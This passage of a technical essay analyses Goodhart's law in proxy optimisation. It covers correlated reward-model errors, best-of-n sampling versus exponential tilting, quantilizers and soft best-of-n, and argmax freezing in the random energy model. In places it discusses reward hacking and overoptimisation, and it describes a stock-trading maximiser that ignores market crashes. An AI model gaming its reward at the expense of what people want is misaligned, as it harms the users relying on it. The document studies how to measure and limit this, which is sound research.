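σ_η² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, this approaches rσ_η² instead of zero. With errors as variable as the target, the correlation of the average with the target is:

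| Number of proxies | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.82 |

When errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of proxies reduces the error no more than averaging two independent ones would. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves under mild assumptions that averaging n reward models makes the resulting model's reward converge to the ideal at a rate of n^(−1/2). An error shared by all the reward models would prevent this convergence, because averaging would not remove it.

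A shared error is also hard to detect. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement among the proxies reflects only the part of the error that averaging reduces. If every proxy overrates confident-sounding answers in the same way, they can agree closely and all be wrong. Their scores would look the same if confidence were part of what people want. Establishing ρ therefore requires measuring the target on at least some answers.

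Those measurements are also noisy. If a stronger judge stands in for the target, its independent errors look like an error common to all the proxies, so the proxies seem worse than they are. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges with independent errors, computing the proxies' errors against each judge separately, and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. The judges' own noise cancels on average in this covariance. They consider the method most credible when the two measurements work differently, such as an exact verifier and a held-out model.

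An equal average is rarely the best combination when some proxies are more accurate than others. For jointly Gaussian scores, the best combination is the regression of the target on all the proxies, and the second ceiling holds with ρ replaced by the correlation between the regression's prediction and the target. Sargood and colleagues prove that an extra proxy cannot lower the best achievable correlation, though weights fitted to limited data may not reach it. In their image-generation experiment, the average held-out correlation was 0.56 with linear weights fitted to 32 target scores and 0.63 with weights fitted to 256. In the Gaussian model, that increase would cut the nats needed for a given gain by about a fifth. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also calibrates the weights of an ensemble, and reports less reward hacking on visual questions and mathematical reasoning without a loss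 of alignment performance.

### Errors that depend on the target

So far the error has been unrelated to the target. It need not be: a reward model might overrate bad answers more than good ones, for instance because padding and flattery are more common in bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, allow any covariance between a Gaussian target and a Gaussian error. They model optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose proxy exceeds a threshold m, and find that for large m the expected target is approximately

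m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, η))/(Var(V) + Var(η) + 2Cov(V, η)).

The fraction Cov(U, V)/Var(U) is the slope of the regression line of V on U. It is also the ratio of the target's gain to the proxy's gain under tilting, so the sign of Cov(U, V) determines whether the target rises, stays flat or falls.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive covariance and hence a rising target. The flat and falling cases need an error that varies more than the target and is negatively related to it. With Var(V) = 1 and Var(η) = 4, for example:

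| Cov(V, η) | Cov(U, V) | ρ | Target gain at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.71 |

In the last row, the target falls from the first nat. A developer who knew this would do better to reverse the sign of the proxy. Tilting leaves Cov(U, V) unchanged, so a dependent Gaussian error cannot make the target rise first and fall later.

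A positive covariance between target and error can be good or bad, depending on what is held fixed. Majka and El-Mhamdi count it as harmful because it lowers the expected target at a given proxy threshold. With Var(V) = 4 and Var(η) = 1, raising the covariance from 0 to 1 lowers the target's share of the proxy gain from 0.80 to 0.71. But it also raises ρ from 0.89 to 0.94, so the target gains more from the same number of nats. The two comparisons give different results because the covariance also increases the proxy's variance, which makes a fixed threshold less extreme.

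Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that the correlation between proxy and target among the selected outcomes tends to zero as the threshold rises, even though the expected target grows without limit. They call this the benign Goodhart's law. The correlation falls because selected outcomes all have similar proxy scores, so the proxy explains little of the remaining variation in the target. With an independent error as variable as the target, the correlation is 0.71 over all outcomes but only about 0.26 among those more than three standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. A proxy can therefore work as well as ever despite a low correlation among a system's highest-scoring outputs. Tilting does not narrow the range of the proxy in this way, so it leaves the correlation unchanged.

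## Best-of-n sampling and selection of a top fraction

Best-of-n sampling optimises a proxy without training. It draws n answers from the base model, scores each with the proxy and returns the highest-scoring one. For jointly Gaussian scores, it achieves at least 90% of the target gain of exponential tilting at the same KL divergence. A cruder rule, which returns a random answer from the top fraction of the base distribution, does clearly worse when the KL divergence is small.

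### The density ratio and its KL divergence

Let F be the proxy's cumulative distribution function, so that F(u) is the probability that a base answer scores at most u, and suppose that ties never happen. For an answer with score U to win, it has to be one of the n draws and the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower, which has probability F(U)^(n−1). Since any of the n draws can be the winner, best-of-n multiplies the answer's base probability by

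n·F(U)^(n−1).

This factor approaches n for the highest-scoring answers. For a median answer and n = 10, it is 10 × 0.5⁹ = 0.02. The KL divergence is the average log of the factor over winning answers:

K = log n + (n − 1) × E[log F(U)].

Under the base distribution, F(U) is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner, it is the largest of n uniform numbers, which has density nx^(n−1), and the average of log x under this density is −1/n. Therefore

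K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the shape of the proxy's distribution doesn't affect which one it selects. Squashing the scores into the range 0 to 1, for example, changes the tilted distribution but not which of n answers scores highest.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution is about one nat less than log n. OpenAI notes that one might have guessed log n, since best-of-n resembles taking the top 1/n of the distribution. However, the best of ten answers sometimes falls outside the top tenth, so best-of-10 changes the distribution less than a strict cutoff would.

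### Ties and small numbers of outcomes

The formula is exact when the proxy has a continuous distribution. Many papers also treated it as exact for language models, which have a finite set of possible answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound in the finite case.

Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 2^(−n). The KL divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of the best-of-n answer, so it can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. It levels off because extra draws change almost nothing once the good answer is nearly certain. The formula, however, gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100, and it keeps growing with n.

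The formula is safe for long answers such as essays and summaries, but not for yes-or-no questions, because its error is small when every possible answer is very unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if all scores are distinct and no answer has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates K by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and no answer likelier than one in a billion, the error is below 0.0002 nats.

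The formula can fail when scores are coarse, even if every answer is rare. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 to correct programs and 0 to the rest, and 20% of base answers pass. With ties broken at random, best-of-n only shifts probability from failing answers to passing ones, so K never exceeds log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. Mroueh proves that the formula is still an upper bound in such cases by writing each score as an increasing function of an exponential random variable, for which the formula is exact. Applying a function can merge outcomes but can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

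Beirami and colleagues also propose estimating K from ε, the base probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. If nε is tiny, the estimate is close to log n − (n − 1)/n. If nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the KL divergence of always giving that answer. They conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true K, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

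### The target gain

For jointly Gaussian scores, the winner's expected proxy is σ_U·e_n above the base mean, where e_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. Best-of-n sees only the proxy, so the regression line carries this gain over to the target as it does for any such rule:

target gain = ρσ_V·e_n.

Dividing by the gain of a tilt with the same K gives the KL efficiency,

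ρσ_V·e_n / (ρσ_V√(2K)) = e_n/√(2K).

A poor proxy reduces the gains from best-of-n sampling and tilting by the same factor, so the correlation cancels and the comparison between them depends only on n.

For two draws, the maximum is their average plus half the distance between them, which gives e₂ = 1/√π ≈ 0.564. There is no convenient formula for general n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing or approximating e_n, and its simulation gives 3.85 at n = 10,000. By symmetry, the expected range of a normal sample is 2e_n. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a range of 5.015 for n = 100, so e₁₀₀ is 2.508.

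| n | K (nats) | e_n | √(2K) | KL efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 0.908 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 0.912 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.539 | 1.675 | 0.919 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.241 | 3.438 | 0.943 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.852 | 4.052 | 0.950 |

With ρ = 0.6 and σ_V = 1, best-of-10 raises the target by 0.92, and a tilt with the same KL divergence of 1.40 nats raises it by 1.00. A tilt matches best-of-10 at only e₁₀²/2 = 1.18 nats.

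The gain is also easy to measure without the Gaussian assumption. The obvious method is to run best-of-n many times and average the target scores of the winners, but OpenAI describes a better one, which it used for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web. Draw N answers once, with N at least n, and rank them by proxy score from worst (1) to best (N). In a random subset of n of these answers, the answer of rank k is the best with probability

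C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the target scores with these weights covers every possible subset at once, and the same N answers serve for every n up to N.

### The two limits

The factor n·F(U)^(n−1) defines a valid distribution for any real n ≥ 1, so n can approach 1 continuously. For n = 1 + ε with ε small, the factor is approximately

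1 + ε(1 + log F(U)).

Since F(U) is uniform, −log F(U) is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. To leading order, K is half the variance of the factor, or ε²/2, so √(2K) is ε. The proxy gain is ε × Cov(U, log F(U)). Dividing this by σ_U × ε gives the correlation between U and log F(U), because log F(U) has a standard deviation of 1. For a Gaussian proxy, this correlation equals the integral of φ(z)²/Φ(z) by Stein's lemma, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The integral is 0.903, which is the KL efficiency in the limit of very light selection.

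e_n is always below √(2 log n), but the ratio of the two tends to 1 as n grows. For any fixed c < 1, the expected number of draws above c√(2 log n) grows without limit, so for large n the maximum almost surely exceeds that level too. Since K is log n minus at most one nat, √(2K) has the same leading behaviour, and the efficiency also tends to 1. The convergence is extremely slow, with a shortfall of roughly log log n/(4 log n), and the efficiency is still only 0.96 at a million draws.

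### Why best-of-n loses a little

Best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, though by a different score. Its factor can be written as

n·F(U)^(n−1) = n × exp((n − 1) log F(U)),

so it tilts by log F(U) with strength n − 1. By the proof that established the tilt as optimal, best-of-n is the best way to raise the expected value of log F(U) for its budget. That isn't quite the same as raising the expected proxy. At high scores F(U) is close to 1 and its log is almost flat, whereas βU keeps rising at the same rate.

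The table below compares the factors by which best-of-10 and a tilt with the same K multiply an answer's base probability.

| Proxy score, in σ_U from the mean | Best-of-10 | Tilt at 1.40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0000006 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 37 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 200 |

Best-of-10 almost never returns an answer a standard deviation below the mean, while the tilt occasionally does. But best-of-10 lacks most of the tilt's preference for exceptional answers, and it hardly favors a score four standard deviations above the mean over one three above. The loss is small because scores that high are rare in the base distribution.

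*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for scores without ties, best-of-n equals an exponential tilt if and only if the proxy has some maximum b and log F is linear below it, with F(u) = exp(c(u − b)) for some c > 0. The distance below the maximum then has an exponential distribution, and for every n, best-of-n is the tilt of strength β = (n − 1)c.

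In their example, the outcome y is uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward is proportional to log y plus a constant. If y can take only d equally spaced values, the match is no longer exact, but for n ≥ 4 the KL divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With n = 10 and d = 100 this is 0.00002 nats.

### Keeping the top fraction

Suppose we fix a cutoff on the proxy and return a random base answer from above it. As with any rule that keeps a fraction q₀ of the outcomes, K = log(1/q₀). For jointly Gaussian scores with the cutoff z standard deviations above the mean, so that 1 − Φ(z) = q₀, the average proxy score above the cutoff is φ(z)/q₀ standard deviations above the mean. The target gain is therefore

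ρσ_V·φ(z)/q₀.

Animal and plant breeders call φ(z)/q₀ the selection intensity. Their standard equation for the response to selection has the same form. It multiplies the intensity by an accuracy, which is a correlation, and by a standard deviation.

| Fraction kept | K (nats) | φ(z)/q₀ | KL efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.82 |
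| 1% | 4.61 | 2.67 | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.37 | 0.91 |

A cutoff is less efficient than best-of-n because it gives an answer just above the line the same boost as the best answer the model can produce. The efficiency is lowest when few answers are discarded. Discarding the worst 10% uses 0.11 nats and raises the proxy by only 0.20 standard deviations, whereas a tilt using the same number of nats would raise it by 0.46. As the kept fraction tends to zero, the efficiency tends to 1, as it does for best-of-n when n grows.

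The quantilizer, an alignment proposal of this form, picks an action at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to agents that maximise expected utility, which take the action with the highest expected score even if the score leaves out something important. In her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor describes a maximiser that is given the task of winning money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

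Quantilizers are attractive because they limit how much any action's probability can increase, whatever the proxy. Keeping the top 1% of actions makes no action more than 100 times as probable as before. If one base action in a million would crash the market, the quantilizer causes a crash with probability at most one in 10,000, even if every such action scores highly. Best-of-n has a similar cap, with n in place of 1/q₀, but exponential tilting by a Gaussian proxy has no cap.

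K is an average of log ratios, so it can't exceed the log of the cap. For a quantilizer the two are equal, so no other rule with the same K has a lower cap. At 4.61 nats, the cap is 100 for a quantilizer and about 270 for best-of-n. If the scores are jointly Gaussian, this protection sacrifices efficiency for no benefit. It is worth the lost efficiency when one suspects that the samples with the highest proxy scores are disastrous.

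### What sampling costs

For large n, K is close to log n − 1, so reaching K nats takes about exp(K + 1) draws. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, as OpenAI points out, and each further nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. The sampling must also be repeated for every prompt, whereas reinforcement learning does its optimisation once, during training.

A different selection rule can't reduce the number of draws by much. Any rule that picks one of n fresh draws can return an answer only if that answer is among them, so no answer's probability rises by more than a factor of n. The KL divergence K is therefore at most log n, and reaching K nats takes at least exp(K) draws. Best-of-n is within a factor of about 2.7 of this minimum.

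A quantilizer that draws answers until one clears its cutoff needs 1/q₀ = exp(K) draws on average, though the cutoff has to be known in advance. For a given gain, it needs fewer draws than best-of-n but has a larger KL divergence. Keeping the top 1% raises the proxy by 2.67 standard deviations, with an average of 100 draws and a divergence of 4.61 nats. Best-of-n needs about 160 draws for the same gain, but its divergence is only 4.08 nats.

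Selecting parts of an answer as the model writes it reduces sampling further. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which the reward is a sum over independent parts, and finds that choosing among whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer. Suppose that an answer consists of ten independent blocks whose Gaussian scores add up to the proxy, each with standard deviation σ_U/√10. Picking the best of six candidates for every block uses 0.96 nats per block, or 9.6 in total, and raises the proxy by 10 × 1.267/√10 = 4.0 standard deviations. The model writes only six answers' worth of text, whereas best-of-n on whole answers would need about 40,000 answers to reach 9.6 nats.

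The reduction in draws is smaller in practice because real blocks are not independent and the proxy has to score unfinished answers. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs with about a tenth of the draws.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n answers and scores them, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(βU). With β = 0 it returns an ordinary base answer. It approaches best-of-n as β grows with n fixed, and the tilt of strength β as n grows with β fixed. It can therefore approximate a tilt without training.

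*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a bound on how good the approximation is:

KL(tilt‖soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(βU) under the base distribution divided by its mean. The gap thus shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate can't be improved in general. The theorem covers finite sets of outcomes, but its proof works whenever exp(βU) has a finite variance, as it does for a Gaussian proxy.

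In the Gaussian case CV² is exp(2K) − 1, where K is the KL divergence of the tilt. For a tilt of 2 nats, 1,000 draws reduce the bound to 0.05 nats. For a tilt of 10 nats, the same bound requires more than nine billion draws. Soft best-of-n is therefore a practical substitute for weak tilts, but the theorem guarantees very little for strong ones. The same exp(2K) factor limits estimates of a tilt's gain from base samples.

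For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most ε as long as β ≤ log(1 + 4nε). With 100 draws and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, β can go up to 3.7. The paper gives an example with three possible answers, of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, in which the rarest has by far the highest reward. Ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the maximum reward attainable at its KL divergence until n reaches about 50. Soft best-of-n, with β adjusted to n, stays close to that maximum throughout.

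Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the distance from the base distribution instead. Soft best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most

log(n/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−β))),

which is zero at β = 0 and rises to log n as β grows. Their β isn't comparable with the one used so far, because they first replace each score with its percentile in the base distribution. Percentiles are uniform rather than Gaussian, and a tilt by them can't multiply any probability by more than exp(β).

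They also find that softening the choice reduces overoptimisation, especially with a low-quality proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can get worse once n is too large. Neither effect can occur when the scores are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated, because the target gain is then proportional to the proxy gain, and taking the maximum of n draws gives the highest expected proxy. Softening the choice at a fixed n therefore lowers the target gain, and its only benefit is a smaller KL divergence.

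### Does best-of-n converge to the tilt?

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n and the optimal tilt become equivalent as answers get longer, in the sense that the KL divergence per token from the tilt to best-of-n tends to zero. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is bounded and is a sum over tokens. For an answer of m tokens, the tilt has a budget of δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and n = exp(mδ).

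The proof first shows that both methods produce answers with nearly the same token frequencies, and hence nearly the same reward per token. It then uses the fact that any distribution within the budget that almost matches the tilt's reward must be close to the tilt.

The assumption that tokens are independent is unrealistic. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax it by letting each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones, with a reward that sums over neighbouring windows, and obtain the same limit. The requirement that n grow exponentially with answer length is harder to relax. At 0.02 nats per token, n must be exp(10), or about 22,000, for a 500-token answer and exp(20), or about 485 million, for a 1,000-token answer. The theorem therefore does not apply when n stays fixed, at 100 for example, as answers get longer.

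The division by m also matters. The two distributions can agree per token while the total divergence between whole answers grows, and the Gaussian model shows this happening. At equal K, the proof of the tilt's optimality makes the divergence from the tilt to best-of-n equal to β times the shortfall in the expected proxy, which comes to

2K × (1 − KL efficiency).

This is 0.23 nats at n = 10, 0.67 at n = 1,000 and about 1.0 at n = 1,000,000. It keeps growing, roughly like half of log log n, because the winner's score varies less as n increases, while the tilt keeps the full spread of the base distribution. But as a share of K, it falls from 16% at n = 10 to 8% at n = 1,000,000.

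Mroueh offers a bound for finite n that would settle the matter if it were tight. For rewards between −M and M and n = exp(K), the divergence is at most

√(2π) × Mβ × (exp(2Mβ) − 1) × exp(−K/2).

The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, but β has to grow too. The tilt changes no probability by more than a factor of exp(2Mβ), so K is at most 2Mβ. The bound is therefore never below √(2π) × K × sinh(K/2), which is 5.9 nats at K = 2, so it can't be used to prove that the two distributions converge as the budget grows.

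Numerical tests give much better results than any of these guarantees. Yang and colleagues tried random base distributions and random rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence was always below 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With a Gaussian proxy it would be as high as 0.67 nats. The way they define rewards may explain the difference. Their reward is the log of a second probability distribution. If one generates that distribution by normalising uniform random numbers, its logs have almost exactly the exponential shape for which best-of-n and the tilt coincide.

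## Hard argmax over a finite set

Hard argmax takes the single outcome with the highest proxy score. Exponential tilting of a Gaussian proxy does not approach hard argmax as the tilting strength β grows, because no outcome has the highest score. The tilted distribution shifts toward higher scores without limit and without narrowing, and the KL divergence grows without bound.

Hard argmax therefore needs a finite set. We draw N outcomes independently from the Gaussian population and keep this set fixed, with a base probability of 1/N for each outcome. The tilt does have a limit here as β grows. It multiplies the odds of the winner, the outcome with the highest proxy score, against the runner-up by exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their proxy scores, so the winner's probability tends to 1.

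### What picking the winner costs

For a distribution q on N equally likely outcomes, the KL divergence is

K(q) = log N − H(q),

where H(q) = −Σ q log q is the entropy of q. Hard argmax has zero entropy, so it costs exactly log N nats. No distribution on the set costs more, though picking the worst outcome costs just as much.

Averaged over random sets, the gain is the same as for best-of-n with n = N:

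target gain = ρσ_V·e_N.

For large N, the gain ρσ_V e_N is close to ρσ_V√(2 log N), the closed form for tilting with K = log N. With N = 8,192, log N is 9.0 nats, √(2 log N) is 4.25, and e_N is 3.80, so hard argmax achieves 90% of the closed-form gain at the same KL divergence. If ρ = 0.6 and σ_V = 1, the gain is 2.28 for hard argmax and 2.55 for the closed form.

### The difference from best-of-n

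Best-of-n also takes the highest-scoring member of a finite set, but it draws a new set each time. Its KL divergence from the population is log n − (n − 1)/n. For 8,192 draws this is 8.0 nats, compared with log n = 9.0 nats for a fixed set of the same size.

The missing nat comes from the losing outcomes. Suppose the winner is at percentile x of the population. The other n − 1 outcomes must then all lie below x. If the pick at x had been random, this would happen with probability x^(n−1), so by the chain rule the constraint contributes −(n − 1) log x nats. The average of log x for a winner is −1/n, so the average contribution is (n − 1)/n nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n omits this contribution because it compares only the distribution of the returned answer with the population.

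The divergence depends on what stays fixed. A laboratory that screens a fixed library of 8,192 compounds and picks the best diverges by 9.0 nats from picking one at random. A chatbot that draws 8,192 new answers for every request and returns the best diverges by 8.0 nats from its base model. If the chatbot instead stored one winning answer and always returned it, the divergence would be log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of that exact text. This can be hundreds of nats for a long answer.

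### Freezing

Physicists have studied the distributions between uniform and hard argmax. *The Random Energy Model* (Derrida, 1980) introduced a simple model of a spin glass, a magnet with random and conflicting interactions. The system has 2^M states with independent Gaussian energies. At temperature T, it occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). With −E as the proxy and 1/T as β, this is exponential tilting on a fixed set of N = 2^M independent scores.

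Derrida's simplest way of solving the model is to count the outcomes at each score. Leaving aside a factor that varies slowly, the expected number of outcomes about x standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is

N exp(−x²/2) = exp(log N − x²/2).

If x is well below √(2 log N), the expected number is large and the actual number varies relatively little around it, so nearly every set has about that many outcomes there. Above √(2 log N) the expected number is less than one, and nearly every set has none.

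The tilt gives each outcome at level x a weight proportional to exp(βσ_U·x). Multiplying the number of outcomes by their weight gives the level's total contribution,

exp(log N − x²/2 + βσ_U·x).

The exponent is largest at x = βσ_U. What happens next depends on whether the set has any outcomes there.

If βσ_U < √(2 log N), the set has many outcomes with proxy values near the tilted mean. To leading order, the tilt then behaves as it does in the full population, and the target gain is ρσ_V√(2K), where K is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the untilted one. The tilted distribution has entropy log N − K, so it spreads its probability over roughly N exp(−K) outcomes.

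If βσ_U > √(2 log N), the set has no points at the level that would otherwise dominate. The largest contribution comes instead from the top of the set, at x = √(2 log N). In Derrida's terms, the system is frozen in its ground state. To leading order, as β increases further, the proxy gain stays at σ_U√(2 log N), the target gain at ρσ_V√(2 log N) and K at log N.

The density of outcomes near the top score explains why so few matter after freezing. The system freezes at strength β_c = √(2 log N)/σ_U. Malatesta (2025) shows in a blog post, *The Random Energy Model*, that at a small distance s below the top score, the density of outcomes is proportional to exp(β_c·s). The tilt gives each of these outcomes a weight proportional to exp(−βs). When β < β_c, the number of outcomes grows with s faster than their weights shrink, so the many outcomes further down dominate. When β > β_c, the weights shrink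 faster, so the top few dominate.

The probability that two independent draws from the tilted distribution give the same outcome is one measure of its concentration. For large N, this probability is close to zero below the freezing strength and averages 1 − β_c/β above it. It varies greatly from one random set to another, however large the sets are. At twice the freezing strength, the average is 0.5, and a formula in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* (Derrida and Mottishaw, 2024) gives a standard deviation of 0.29. At this strength, the outcome with the highest proxy value has nearly all the probability in some sets, while in others several outcomes have similar probabilities.

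### A set of 8,192 outcomes

To leading order, freezing should occur at βσ_U = 4.25 for N = 8,192, with K at its limit of 9.0 nats. The corner is sharp only in very large sets. The table compares this approximation with exact averages over random sets of 8,192 independent Gaussian scores. Gains are in standard deviations of the proxy, and multiplying them by ρσ_V gives the target gain.

| βσ_U | Leading-order gain | Average gain | Average K (nats) | √(2K) |
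|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4.25 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 8.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Hard argmax | 4.2 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

As a function of β, the gain starts to fall below the formula well before the freezing point. K also falls below its formula, reaching only 6.0 of the 9.0 nats at the freezing point. As a function of K, the gain follows the square-root curve much more closely, staying within 3% of it at 6 nats and ending 10% below it. Derrida found the same asymmetry in the physical model, where the corrections to the large-system result vanish very quickly above the freezing temperature and very slowly below it.

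The limit of log N nats also appears in importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution to represent another. Tilting a set of population draws is an example. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, about exp(K) draws are both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates. N draws can therefore represent a tilt of up to about log N nats.

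This cutoff is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. For Gaussian scores, the log ratio of new to old probability has a standard deviation of √(2K) under the tilt, so outcomes far rarer than one in exp(K) still contribute to the average. At βσ_U = 3, the population tilt has a K of 4.5 nats, so exp(K) is about 90. Even with a set of 8,192, about 90 times larger, the average gain is about 6% too low.

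### Does a softer choice protect the target?

In this model, hard argmax lies at the end of the same square-root curve as weaker tilts. Going from βσ_U = 4.25 to hard argmax uses 3 nats, a third of the total, but raises the proxy by only 0.4 standard deviations. Much of the 3 nats goes into separating outcomes with nearly equal scores. In a set of 8,192, the second-highest score is on average only 0.25σ_U below the highest. Choosing between those two outcomes by a coin flip uses 0.69 fewer nats and, with ρ = 0.6, lowers the expected target by less than 0.08σ_V.

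As with soft best-of-n, the target gain stays proportional to the proxy gain, so the hardest choice gives the largest target gain if ρ is positive. If ρ is negative, a softer choice still lowers the target, but by less, only because it raises the proxy less.

John Maxwell argues this informally in *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He argues that if a proxy is the thing one wants plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one should maximise it as hard as possible, because the highest scores tend to combine high noise with high value. He stresses that the noise must stay constant, since a machine-learning model may be noisier on unfamiliar inputs, and the top scores could then be mostly noise.

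An experiment in the same discussion shows that the search method matters too. It used one small neural network as the true score and a second, trained on 50 of the first network's values, as the proxy. It then compared points with equal proxy scores. Points chosen as the best of 100 random samples had the same average true score as ordinary random points, as expected of any selection that uses only the proxy. Points found by 50 steps of gradient-based search on the proxy had lower true scores. When the proxy was trained to match the true score's slopes instead of its values, gradient search did better than random sampling. The formulas for hard argmax apply to choosing from a list drawn without regard to the proxy, but a search that follows the proxy's slope changes which outcomes get onto the list.

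Softness can help when the scores are not jointly Gaussian. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analyse a model in which a judge penalises each answer by its squared distance from the judge's own estimate of a number. Soft best-of-n then selects one of k candidates using the judge's scores. If the judge's estimate is far enough off, the error starts to rise again beyond some finite k, and for a given k there is a best degree of softness. They observed a similar optimum when language models answered school mathematics problems and a second model scored the answers.

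Suppose, for example, that candidates are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the true value is 1, and the judge's estimate is 3. A random candidate has a mean squared error of 2. Hard selection from an unlimited supply returns 3, with an error of 4. A moderate tilt moves the candidates towards the truth without carrying them far past it, and reduces the error to 0.64. The true score peaks at 1 and the judge's score at 3, so between those values the judge's score rises as the true score falls. Jointly Gaussian scores have no such peaks, so selection cannot overshoot in this way.

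### The winner and the true best outcome

Someone who could see the target would choose the outcome with the highest V, which is on average σ_V·e_N above the mean. The proxy's winner falls short of it by

(1 − ρ)σ_V·e_N,

or about (1 − ρ)σ_V√(2 log N) for large N. With N = 8,192 and ρ = 0.6, the shortfall is 1.52σ_V. It grows with N, even though the winner itself keeps improving, because a larger set also contains better outcomes that the proxy fails to pick out.

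The winner's average target score is 2.28 standard deviations above the mean. This is near the 99th percentile, so about 90 of the 8,192 outcomes would beat an outcome at that level. Choosing the best of just 55 random outcomes by the true target would do equally well on average. To leading order, choosing by the proxy from N outcomes gives the same average target score as choosing by the target from N^(ρ²) outcomes, which is the 1/ρ² rule for nats applied to set sizes. For ρ = 0.6 and N = 8,192, the rule gives only 26 outcomes instead of 55 because e_N approaches √(2 log N) so slowly.

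### The correlation among winners

Tilting the full Gaussian population leaves the correlation between proxy and target at ρ, however strong the tilt. Hard argmax over one set selects a single outcome, for which correlation is undefined. The winners' proxy and target scores have a correlation only across repeated selections, each from a newly drawn set.

*The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) studies this kind of repetition in statistics. An analyst tries many analyses of the same quantity, each unbiased on its own, and reports the highest result. With 2,981 independent analyses, the reported estimate is on average 3.54 standard errors too high, but its standard deviation across repeated studies is only 0.33 standard errors. Separate studies therefore agree closely on a wrong answer, even though the probability that two of them pick the same analysis is only 1 in 2,981.

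For large N, the variance of the maximum of N independent standard normal variables is approximately

π²/(12 log N).

It shrinks because the number of outcomes falls off ever more steeply towards the top, which leaves the maximum little room to vary.

Biau also considers an analyst who selects by one score and reports another. The result carries over directly to a proxy and a target, except that the shift Biau treats as a bias is here a gain. If M is the winner's proxy score in standard deviations above the mean, the winner's target score is

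V = μ_V + σ_V(ρM + √(1 − ρ²)·E),

where E is a standard normal variable independent of M. With s for the standard deviation of M, the correlation among winners is

ρs/√(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.6 and s = 0.33 this is 0.24. The mean target gain is still 0.6 × 3.54 = 2.1σ_V, and fewer than 1% of winners have a target score below the population average. The winners' target scores remain widely spread (standard deviation 0.82σ_V) because selecting on the proxy does not narrow E.

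The correlation among winners tends to zero as N grows, as in the benign Goodhart's law of Majka and El-Mhamdi, but very slowly. With ρ = 0.6, it doesn't fall to 0.1 until N is around 10²⁰.

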